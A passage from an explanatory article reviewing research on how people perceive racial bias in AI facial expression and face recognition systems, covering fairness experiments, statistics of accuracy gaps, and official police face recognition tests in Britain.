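This resembles the earlier finding that students of both races blamed prejudice more when someone of another race rejected them. But the analysis compared matched and mismatched pairs, combining Black people who met a white avatar with white people who met a Black one. An average difference of about 0.37 points could mean that both groups rated mismatched avatars that much higher, or that Black participants rated them about 0.8 points higher and white participants no higher. The first result would support the idea that race affects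 everyone's judgement in the same way, and the second that experience of discrimination makes people more suspicious.

### Why the results diverge

One explanation is that experience of discrimination matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. An assistant that mishears a request might be biased or might just work badly, and Black participants reacted more strongly to it. *Racial bias in AI training data* found that they also rated a facial expression system as more biased when all the unhappy faces in its training data were Black. A page of white babies is less ambiguous, and the participant's race made little difference in that case. This explanation would reconcile the two predictions, but it came after the results. Researchers could test it by showing Black and white participants a system that misreads either one Black face in four or ten out of ten. If ambiguity is the reason, the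 racial difference in ratings should be larger when the system misreads one in four.

The experiments also differed in whether participants were targets or observers. The voice assistant misunderstood the participants themselves, whereas the image searches left out other people. Black participants in the Emotion Reader experiment were in between, because they watched a system misread strangers of their own race. Race might have a larger effect if a system misread a photograph that participants had just taken of their own face.

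People of different races may feel differently about even a blatant case of racial bias without judging it differently. Cui, in *Blame the Bot?*, gave 112 white and 112 non-white people a story about a racist hiring decision by a person or an AI system. In some versions the decision came with racial slurs. Participants' race did not significantly change how upset they were or whom they blamed, but non-white participants reported more resentment. Whether race appears to matter here therefore depends on whether resentment or blame is measured.

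Kim and colleagues asked participants to imagine errors and told them exactly who had lost out, so the study did not test whether people would notice a pattern in errors they see. In ordinary life, people rarely know what interest rate a bank offered their friend. Reactions to imagined errors may also reflect how people think they should feel. A white participant who has just been asked to think of a friend of colour may want to show concern when that friend loses out.

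Broad racial categories can hide differences too. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans reported by Capital B, 47% of Black respondents, 64% of Asian respondents and 54% of white respondents who saw racial bias in hiring as an issue thought AI could reduce it. If a study combined equal numbers of these Black and Asian respondents as "people of colour", the figure for the group would be 55.5%. The study would find almost no difference from white respondents, even though Black respondents were more sceptical than white respondents and Asian respondents were less so. Kim and colleagues and Kingsley and colleagues both used a combined category.

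Comparing racial groups requires many more participants than most studies have. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) had 85 participants, including 54 white, 15 Asian and 12 Black people. A comparison of its Black and white participants could reliably detect only a very large difference (a Cohen's d of about 0.9). An experiment would need about 1,400 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effect of unequal accuracy on Black participants' ratings and its effect on white participants' ratings. About 350 people of each race would see the unequal system, and another 350 of each would see an equal one. Including Asian participants in the same numbers would take 700 more people.

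## Do people treat every gap in accuracy as bias?

Emotion Reader got every white face right and every Black face wrong. Gaps in real systems are usually much smaller, and people may learn of them from a table of figures, sometimes with an explanation. Experiments on such cases suggest that people do not treat every gap as bias. Some people even rate unequal accuracy as fairer than equal accuracy.

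### A gap of five percentage points

Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts*, ran 1,492 photographs through four gender classification systems. All four misclassified Black women more often than any other group. The researchers used the results from one system, Kairos, in two online experiments because its accuracy gap was subtle. They avoided Deepface, which labelled only about 20% of Black women correctly, because they expected people to judge it highly biased however its results were presented.

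Participants saw the counts in this table, but not the percentages:

| Group | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 164 | 16 | 91% |
| Black men | 145 | 6 | 96% |

This gap is between Black women and Black men. Without white faces for comparison, participants could not tell whether the system worked better for one race than another. In the full test, Kairos's accuracy on women varied by race more than chance would explain, but the experiments left out those differences.

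Even the gap between women and men could be due to chance. If the system were equally likely to misread both, we would expect about 12 of the 22 errors to be on women's faces and 10 on men's. The actual counts were 16 and 6. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that an equally accurate system would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold. The same percentages from twice as many faces would give a p-value of about 0.01. Someone who looked at the table could therefore reasonably be unsure whether the system was biased.

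Each participant also saw the results as averaged faces. Software blended the photographs behind each number in the table into one composite, such as the average Black woman whom the system had labelled a man. Participants believed that the table and the composites described two companies' algorithms. They rated each algorithm from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased), so a lower number means more perceived bias, the reverse of Chen and Sundar's scale:

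| Participants | Table of counts | Averaged faces | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228 people, mostly white | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.12 |
| 223 Black people | 4.09 | 3.61 | 0.27 |

The difference between the two formats was statistically significant only among the Black participants, and even there it was small. Both samples gave the table of counts almost the same rating, very close to the midpoint.

In this within-subjects design, each person rated both algorithms, rather than only one as in the Emotion Reader experiments. This makes small differences easier to detect, because a person's general attitude to AI affects both of their ratings. It also invites people to compare the algorithms, and when asked directly, about half of each sample said the two were similarly biased.

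Neither experiment included a system that was equally accurate for women and men, so the ratings can't show how much suspicion the five-point gap caused. People might have given the same near-neutral answer to a table with equal error rates because they had no strong opinion about an unfamiliar company's software.

The two formats also contained different information. The composites left out the counts, so the average of six mislabelled men took up as much space as the average of 145 correctly labelled men. But the composites showed, as the table did not, that the correctly labelled women and the mislabelled men had lighter skin on average than the other two groups. This suggests that the system associated darker skin with men. The Black participants may have been reacting to which people the system mislabelled rather than how often it did so.

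Owens and colleagues suggest that Black participants may be more sensitive to algorithmic bias because it often affects them, or may be better at seeing small differences between Black faces. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that the two samples differed is weak. Switching from the table to the composites lowered the average rating by 0.48 points among Black participants and by 0.17 in the mostly white sample. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between those two drops is borderline statistically significant.

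Seeing the composites also made Black participants find the software less acceptable for airport security, identity verification and targeted advertising. In the mostly white sample, only the rating for advertising fell significantly.

The researchers did not establish how perceived bias changes with the size of the gap. A study could test this by keeping the table format the same and varying the numbers, from equal accuracy to a gap as wide as Deepface's. It would show whether perceived bias rises steadily or only once the gap passes a size that people think matters. People may also disagree about that size. When participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) set their own fairness thresholds, one chose 0% where another chose 20%.

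### Figures can draw attention to a gap or away from it

People seem to notice a gap more when they can easily calculate it. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked 1,326 people to choose between pairs of investment models. One model in each pair paid men and women equally, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to both, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text, but 34.8% when they saw bar charts. The researchers think people are more likely to work out the difference when they read numbers in text, and to focus on the tallest bar when they see a chart.

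Self-interest also mattered. Among people investing for themselves, 68.5% of women and 49.6% of men chose the fair model when the alternative disadvantaged their own gender. When the alternative favoured their gender, those figures fell to 26.1% and 17.3%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers' fairness ratings depended more on whether the algorithm had passed or failed them than on whether its error rates were equal across groups.

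In a further experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one of two models as biased. People were then less likely to choose that model, even when it was the fairer one, and the label affected their choices more than the record of unequal returns did. People may therefore judge a system mainly by its performance when they have nothing else to go on, but defer to an explicit verdict when someone gives them one. However, the experiment concerned money and gender, and a label might have less influence on people who see a picture of a misread smile than on people who see a row of percentages.

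Accuracy statistics can also hide a gap. Correll and colleagues gave some participants accuracy statistics for their bar exam model, which failed every Black man and passed everyone else. Those participants rated its racial fairness at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9 among people who did not see the statistics. The model's overall accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% it would have reached by passing every candidate. Few candidates were Black men, so wrongly failing many of them barely lowered the overall figure.

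An overall accuracy figure and separate figures for each group can therefore have opposite effects on how people judge a system. A company could truthfully advertise that its facial expression system is 94% accurate without mentioning that most of the errors affect a small minority of users.

### When the gap comes with a reason

Some accuracy gaps arise because one group's cases are harder to classify. Suppose 2% of one group and 20% of another have a disease. Software that always answers "healthy" is right for 98% of the first group and 80% of the second, although it treats everyone identically. When differences in the groups' data make the best achievable accuracy differ too, researchers call the problem infra-marginality.

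Something similar could happen with faces. The people who labelled AffectNet agreed much more often about happy faces than about neutral ones. If one group's photographs contained more neutral expressions, a system might score lower on that group without using race. But that would not explain why a system misread equally clear smiles more often on Black faces than on white ones.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, published in March 2026, tested whether people accept such a reason. Its 85 participants read about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The researchers avoided real racial groups so that participants would not bring in their own associations.

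The questions varied two pieces of background information. The first was how accurate a model was when trained and tested on each race separately. Participants read that the two accuracies were equal, read that they differed by 10 percentage points, or read nothing about them. The second was how much training data existed for each race. Participants read that the amounts were equal, that Race A had three times as much, or that Race A had 20 times as much, or they read nothing about the amounts. Every participant answered questions about all 28 combinations.

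For each combination, participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, the choices were:

| Final system | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as in the separate models | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the two equal systems as fairer than the unequal one. When they had no information about separate models, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, the unequal system received the highest average rating. Its lead over the equal system set at the average was statistically significant, but its lead over the one set at the higher level was less certain, and in three of four comparisons was significant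 only at the looser 10% level.

That preference is strange because the unequal system detects cancer less accurately in Race B than the system that is 88% accurate for everyone, and no more accurately in Race A. The researchers suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged any departure from it as less fair. Participants may also have doubted that a combined system could improve so much for Race B, or taken "fair" to mean that accuracy reflected how hard each group's cases were.

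The amount of training data seemed to affect whether people accepted this reason. When the group with higher accuracy had three or 20 times more data, the unequal system still had the highest average rating, but its lead was no longer significant. The developers could have fixed a shortage of data. When the group with higher accuracy had less data, participants rated the unequal system significantly fairer in three of four comparisons, perhaps because they concluded that that group's cases were easier. But the study does not report a direct comparison of the two situations, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

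Unlike most people who saw skewed photographs, these participants reasoned about training data. They read a sentence stating the imbalance, and they were likely to know why it mattered. The researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded others for answering too quickly or inconsistently. The result may not generalize to the public.

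Another possible reason for accepting a gap is that closing it would make the system worse. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people which of three medical algorithms was morally preferable:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Compromise | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

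People put more weight on accuracy, and less on equality, when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. Someone who cares about women could still choose the most accurate algorithm, because it detects cancer in women more accurately than the equal algorithm does, and only one point less accurately than the compromise. Many of the 12 parents and social workers interviewed for *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) also said they would accept unequal accuracy across groups if equalising it made the predictions worse overall.

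People disagree more about unequal treatment when the reason for it is historical injustice. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political views disliked algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups. When a hiring algorithm favoured marginalised groups instead, liberals rated it as highly as one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as a discriminatory one. For bail algorithms, the disagreement was between participants from racial minorities and those from the dominant racial group. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust in the past made no difference. The experiments tested algorithms that favoured some groups, not ones that made more errors on some groups,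 but people could disagree in the same way about a face-reading system that works better for Black people than for white people.

### Do people judge fairness by accuracy at all?

Computer scientists call equal accuracy across groups error parity. Srivastava and colleagues found that it hardly matched people's judgements of bias. If people treated every accuracy gap as bias, the match should have been close.

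The participants, 100 for crime prediction and 100 for skin cancer prediction, answered up to 20 questions each. Every question showed ten imaginary people, with their race and gender, what two algorithms had predicted for them, and what was true. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. After each answer, software chose the next question to narrow down, as quickly as possible, which of four rules the person might be following. One rule was error parity, and another was demographic parity, which requires that each group receive a given prediction equally often. The other two compared particular types of error.

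Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Error parity matched the choices of none in the crime scenario and 3% in the cancer scenario. One participant explained their choice by writing that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning whether the prediction was right.

People may still care about errors. Demographic parity is easier to check because it only requires counting predictions, whereas error parity requires comparing each prediction with the truth and then comparing the groups. The two algorithms in every question also had the same overall accuracy, so neither stood out as making more mistakes. And a prediction of crime or cancer is bad news for the person who receives it, whereas a "happy" or "sad" label on a stranger's photograph does no obvious harm, so viewers have little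 to judge except whether it is correct.

In a small follow-up, the researchers calculated the measures for participants and showed them in a menu. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, so the effort of comparing errors does not seem to explain the result there. In the cancer scenario it matched only 9 of 20, though it was still the best match overall.

Later studies used other methods and found less support for demographic parity. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, gave 502 people pairs of models for deciding who gets bail. Each model was equal between Black and white defendants in one respect and unequal in another, since a real system often can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. One pair looked like this:

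| Model | Accuracy for the two groups | Wrongly denied bail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 61% and 61% | 45% and 24% |
| Equal wrongful denials | 79% and 53% | 35% and 35% |

People tended to prefer the model with equal wrongful denials, despite its 26-point gap in accuracy. A sizeable minority strongly disagreed. Being jailed by mistake is worse than being released by mistake, but an accuracy figure counts both equally. The same could apply to a facial expression system that scores job interviews, where only some errors harm the applicant.

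Harrison and colleagues also found that participants leaned towards calling most of the models unbiased. They singled out one exception, a model that granted bail equally often to both groups but wrongly denied it more often to Black defendants. Some participants called a model unbiased but still unfair, for example because it wrongly denied bail to too many people of both races. Researchers who ask only about fairness may therefore mistake a general dislike of errors for a judgement about bias.

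Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries about hiring and awards. In the United States and Japan, the most popular measure was equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. French participants most often chose equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Chinese participants' choices varied with the scenario, with equalized odds the most popular overall. The survey did not offer error parity as an option, so we can't tell whether more people would have chosen it than in 2019. But the results count against the idea that ordinary people generally think of fairness as demographic parity.

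Many participants in such studies may not have understood the measures they were choosing between. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained one of four hiring rules to each of 349 people and then tested them on it. The average score was 53%, which is not far above guessing because most of the questions had only two possible answers. People with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Participants had the most trouble with the rule that qualified men and qualified women must be rejected equally often, perhaps because they couldn't see why a fair employer would reject qualified people at all. People's scores were unrelated to how well they thought they understood their rule.

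Comprehension was also a problem in the four-country survey. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only people who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, which left 284 of the 1,000 Americans and 241 of the 1,000 French participants. The French participants favoured equal numbers, which is also the easiest measure to understand, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have picked it for that reason or at random.

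Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a fairness rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it. The correlation was only 0.11, so understanding accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people liked the rules. The researchers still worry that people who don't understand a rule may be less likely to object to it.

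## When is the judgement mistaken?

Someone who judges a facial expression system by the errors they see can suspect bias in a system that reads every group equally well, or see nothing wrong with one that works worse for Black people. Short demonstrations make both mistakes likely. Even someone who knows the exact size of an accuracy gap between groups can misunderstand what it means.

### False alarms from four faces

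The biased version of Emotion Reader got two white faces right and two Black faces wrong. Suppose a real system had produced that display, and that its two errors were equally likely to fall on any of the four faces. There are six ways to place them:

| Where the two errors fall | Ways | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Black faces | 1 | 17% |
| Both on white faces | 1 | 17% |
| One on each | 4 | 67% |

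If a system makes two errors on two white and two Black faces, both errors fall on the Black faces one time in six by chance alone. This pattern quickly becomes less likely in bigger displays. All the errors fall on the Black faces one time in 20 with three errors on three faces of each race, and one time in 70 with four errors on four faces of each race. A complete failure on the white faces would be just as surprising, so a fair test counts both patterns, which doubles these chances. Four faces of each race is then the smallest display in which total failure on one group would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

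This calculation takes the two errors as given. How often an unbiased system produces such a display also depends on its accuracy. If it reads 80% of faces correctly in both groups, it gets two white faces right 64% of the time and two Black faces wrong 4% of the time, so both happen together in 2.6% of displays. But a viewer might also become suspicious on seeing one error on a Black face and none on a white one. The last column below counts every display with more errors on Black faces than on white ones:

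| Accuracy for both groups | Both white right, both Black wrong | Any gap against Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.8% | 31% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 16% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2% |

A mediocre system therefore causes many more false alarms than a good one, even if it is equally mediocre for everyone.

The problem gets worse when many people use the same system and only some of them speak up. If 10,000 people each watch the 80% system read four faces, two Black and two white, about 256 will see it fail on only the two Black faces. If they all post screenshots, their matching complaints will look like overwhelming evidence of bias. About as many people will have seen the reverse pattern, but they may have had no reason to mention it.

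Seen this way, the near-neutral average rating from people who saw Emotion Reader fail on Black faces was a sensible response to four results.

### Harder pictures and disputed answers

A larger sample deals with chance, but not with differences between the pictures. Suppose a system reads 95% of well-lit faces and 65% of badly lit ones, whatever the person's race:

| Group | Well-lit pictures | Badly lit pictures | Accuracy |
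|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 20 | 89% |
| Black | 50 | 50 | 80% |

The nine-point gap would remain even after a million pictures. It would disappear only if someone compared faces that were equally well lit.

Lighting causes real gaps in accuracy. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of face recognition tests by the US standards institute, attributes some failures to match two pictures of the same person to under-exposed photographs of dark-skinned people and over-exposed photographs of fair-skinned people. Cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people also cause failures, because the angle of the face changes.

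Whether calling such a gap biased is a false alarm depends on what the person is judging. If the camera at an airport gate under-exposes dark skin every day, the gate works worse for Black travellers and they are right to complain, although a new algorithm might not help them. If a demonstration happened to use darker pictures of one group than the system normally receives, the demonstration is misleading.

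Systems that read expressions pose a further difficulty, because the "correct" answer is itself a human judgement that race can affect. In *Facing Prejudice* (2003), Hugenberg and Bodenhausen showed white Americans short films of Black and white faces that changed gradually from angry to happy, or became angry. Participants indicated when they saw the anger end or begin. Those with more implicit prejudice, measured by a test of automatic associations, saw anger more readily in the Black faces, but not in similar white ones. Participants' stated views on race did not predict the effect. In *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces* (2020), Halberstadt, Cooke and colleagues found that 178 trainee teachers were more likely to mistake Black children's expressions for anger than white children's.

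If the people who label test images share this tendency, an audit can go wrong in both directions. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people all have neutral expressions, but annotators label 15 of the Black faces and 5 of the white ones angry:

| System | Agreement on white faces | Agreement on Black faces | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every face neutral | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Copies the annotators | 100% | 100% | None |

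The first system labels every face correctly but appears biased, while the second wrongly detects anger three times as often in Black faces and still passes the audit perfectly. Ordinary viewers have the same problem as the audit, because they count a label as an error only if they disagree with it. Viewers who expect Black men to look angry will therefore miss some of the second system's errors.

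These studies found the bias in ambiguous or changing expressions and in brief judgements, so it should matter less for a broad smile. Mock systems that use clear expressions largely avoid the problem, but real systems also have to classify half-smiles and blank looks.

### Gaps too small to notice

When a system is accurate, people who see it read only a few faces are more likely to miss a real racial gap in accuracy than to see one that doesn't exist. If a system reads 99% of white faces and 97% of Black faces correctly, its error rate is three times as high for Black faces. Yet 92% of people who see it read two faces of each race will see no errors (0.99² × 0.97²). Of the remaining 8%, about a quarter will see errors only on white faces and may suspect that the system is biased against white people.

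Even after ten faces of each race, 67% of viewers will have seen no mistake. A larger gap in accuracy is also easy to misjudge. If accuracy is 95% for white faces and 90% for Black faces, after ten of each, 48% of viewers will have seen more errors on Black faces, 35% equal numbers, and 18% more errors on white faces.

Researchers who want to detect a gap reliably need far more pictures than any user is likely to watch. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% threshold:

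| Accuracy for the two groups | Gap | Faces needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | About 60 |
| 95% and 90% | 5 points | About 430 |
| 99% and 97% | 2 points | About 770 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 point | About 14,700 |

The numbers come from dividing the random variation in the two accuracy rates by the square of the gap, so halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed. The 2-point gap in the third row needs fewer pictures than that rule suggests because rates near 100% vary less. The numbers apply when each picture shows a different person. Ten pictures of the same man are weaker evidence than pictures of ten different men, because a system that misreads him once will probably misread him again.

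People who saw Emotion Reader get all four faces right firmly rejected the idea that it was biased, and they were the most at risk of being mistaken. A system with 90% accuracy on white faces and only 50% on Black faces would also get all four right about one time in five.

### What official tests have found

Face recognition offers the best evidence on real gaps in accuracy, because governments test it and there is no dispute about whether two pictures show the same person. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false match links two different people, while a missed match fails to link two pictures of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

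The most striking recent figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software with which British police search the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, and the software lists the most similar faces among stored photographs. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in a test database of about 180,000 police custody photographs. Any name that came back was therefore wrong:

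| Threshold | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in 18 searches for Black volunteers produced a false match, compared with one in 2,500 for white volunteers. The white rate is very uncertain, since its standard error is as large as the rate, but the gap is much too big to be due to chance.

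A different test of the same software could have failed to show the racial gap. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database, so accuracy on this measure could hardly have differed by race. At the 0.80 threshold, a test on Black men alone would have given a false-match rate of 0.4%, while the rate for Black women was 9.9%.

At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the rate of correct matches now differed by race. The software found the right person for 97.9% of the pictures of Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, whereas a missed match may let a guilty person go and leave the victim's case unsolved.

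Few people outside the police could have known about any of this. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But in November 2026 police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know a match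 was only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage.

A test can find no statistically significant bias and still miss a real one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that compares passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. It used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the test produced seven false alerts. The laboratory found no significant racial difference and counted the software as equitable at that setting.

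Seven alerts are too few to support much of a conclusion, and they came from only three people, two Black and one Asian. If race made no difference, all three would be non-white about 20% of the time. At a slightly looser threshold of 50, ten people set off false alerts and again none was white, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The software is probably still biased at 55, but it makes too few errors there for the test to detect how they are distributed by race.

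London's Metropolitan Police has faced the same objection over a different system. The force says in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that independent testing found the system "accurate and balanced" with regard to ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Pete Fussey, a British professor, replied that this claim is based on only seven false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

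The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten more false alerts, from the force's own records of more than three million scanned faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even ten errors can be strong evidence if the imbalance is large enough relative to the share of Black people among those scanned. If half of those scanned were Black and false alerts fell at random, eight or more of ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 30% were Black, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. Without knowing that share, we can't use the raw count to support either the force's reassurance or an accusation of bias.

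NIST runs larger tests, but they compare pairs of portraits, while a police search compares one face with a whole database. Each NIST pair shows good-quality portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, and the threshold is set so that an algorithm wrongly matches about 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. At that threshold, a search that made 180,000 comparisons would produce about five false matches. Searches therefore need much stricter thresholds, and the two sets of rates can't be compared directly. NIST adds that a gap between groups can grow in a search if the affected group appears in both the database and the pictures that police submit.

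Both bodies nevertheless find gaps in false matches that good photography does not remove. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these gaps persisted in September 2026 even as the ranking of the best algorithms changed. But accuracy does not require such gaps. In an earlier study of database searches, NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Hosseini and colleagues found the reverse for expression systems.

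### Errors that people look at and still miss

A false match between two similar faces is much harder to recognise than an obvious mistake, such as labelling a smiling man "sad". Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (October 2026) show this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They mixed pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as highly similar with pairs that showed the same person. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs, on a scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same.

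The researchers sorted the false matches by how strict a threshold would have to be to reject them. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of those that would pass only a loose threshold, but 21% of those that would pass the strictest threshold tested. The share they accepted therefore more than doubled, while the share they detected fell from about 91% to 79%. (The paper's discussion mistakenly says that detection fell by more than half.) Volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, so they were hardly reluctant to say that two people were different.

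Stricter settings are still safer overall. In ten million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept nearly 900 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would produce 100, of which they would accept about 20. The false matches that pass the stricter threshold are the most convincing ones, so an investigator who finds a match persuasive at a glance has weaker evidence than he thinks.

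The volunteers saw good photographs and did not know what the algorithm had decided. Police often have blurred images and know that the computer has reported a match, so they may do worse than the volunteers, although trained examiners would probably do better. On the hardest pairs, volunteers accepted significantly more false matches from two of the algorithms than from the other two, even though all four were about equally accurate.

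Edakoth and colleagues did not report results by race, which are needed to judge bias. People are generally worse at telling apart strangers of another race, so a viewer could overlook more false matches in the group that has the most. Suppose a system makes 10 false matches among white people and 20 among Black people, and a white viewer notices 90% of the errors among white people and 60% of those among Black people. She sees 9 errors and 12, so Black people appear to be falsely matched a third more often than white people, when the system actually makes twice as many errors among them.

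Added information can also conceal a gap. In their bar exam experiment, published in July 2026, Correll and colleagues put "trust junk" around the predictions of their model that failed every Black man. Trust junk is accurate detail that makes a system look trustworthy without helping anyone evaluate it. Participants rated this model as fair most often in the two versions with the most explanation.

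One of the additions was true but misleading. The fullest version displayed the three past candidates most similar to the one under review, along with their real exam results. Most Black men in the data had passed, so the display suggested that Black men did well. The model's predictions for the same three people would have revealed its bias. The designers also listed every kind of information in the training data, such as grades and class rank, which implied that the model used it all, when it used only race and gender.

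The deception worked on nearly all of the 83 participants. Only three gave even a partly correct account of what drove the predictions, and none gave a fully correct one. One participant wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias".

The ratings are less clear-cut than these comments. Of the four fairness ratings, only perceived racial fairness differed significantly between the versions. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics moved in the same direction, but by amounts that chance could explain. The average rating for racial fairness was the same in both of the fuller versions, so the similar candidates and extra charts did not add to the effect of the accuracy figures alone. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss extreme discrimination, but weaker evidence that each additional detail makes them more likely to miss it.

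### Mistakes about the cause

Someone who correctly measures a gap in accuracy may still misidentify its cause. Skewed training data is the familiar explanation, and NIST lists it as one possible cause of gaps in false matches. But balancing the training data does not always close a gap, and the makeup of a test or watchlist can produce one by itself.

In the live recognition test, for example, the software recognised volunteers most often at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July (93%) and least often on Oxford Street three weeks earlier (84%). More of the Black volunteers took part on the Piccadilly Circus date. At the loosest threshold that the laboratory analysed in detail, the software recognised 97.4% of Black volunteers and 94.2% of white volunteers. Part of that difference may come from where they walked, but somebody who saw only those two percentages could conclude that the software favours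 Black people.

Anyone who took a high recognition rate as good news would also misread the same table of results. At that threshold, the software was better at finding Black people who were on the list, but 7.0% of Black volunteers' walks past the cameras set off a false alert, compared with 0.3% of white volunteers' walks.

A watchlist's racial makeup affects who gets false alerts, because software usually confuses people with others of their own race, sex and age. Imagine an algorithm with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any two people of the same race, and no chance of matching people of different races. If the watchlist holds 500 Black faces and 100 white ones, each Black passer-by has 500 chances in a million of a false alert and each white passer-by has 100. The algorithm is identical for both groups, but Black people suffer five times the rate of false alerts. A watchlist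 like this could have contributed to the eight false alerts in ten in London, in which case the remedy would lie with whoever compiled the list.

### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

The opposite mistake is to assume that equal accuracy leaves nobody worse off. HireMe mislabelled every candidate's neutral face but still disadvantaged one group, because only some of the wrong labels were flattering. In policing, the inequality can begin before the software runs.

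South Wales officers can photograph someone in the street and search for the face with a phone. In 2025, 24% of the people they chose to scan this way came from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. A person from a minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned. Minorities account for 11% of arrests in the area, and the ratio is still about 2.6 when measured against arrests instead of population. Because officers choose whom to scan, a flawless algorithm would leave both ratios unchanged. If the algorithm made errors at the same rate for every group, minorities would still experience about four times as many errors per person as white people, because they are scanned more often.

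The National Physical Laboratory worked through a similar case for the Police National Database. It asked whose faces would come first in the list of wrong matches if the pictures that police submitted had different racial mixes. The figures are for a threshold of 0.70, and the middle column is the group's share of arrests among the six groups of Asian, Black and white men and women:

| Group | Wrong matches if all six groups are searched equally | Share of arrests | Wrong matches if searches follow arrests |
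|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
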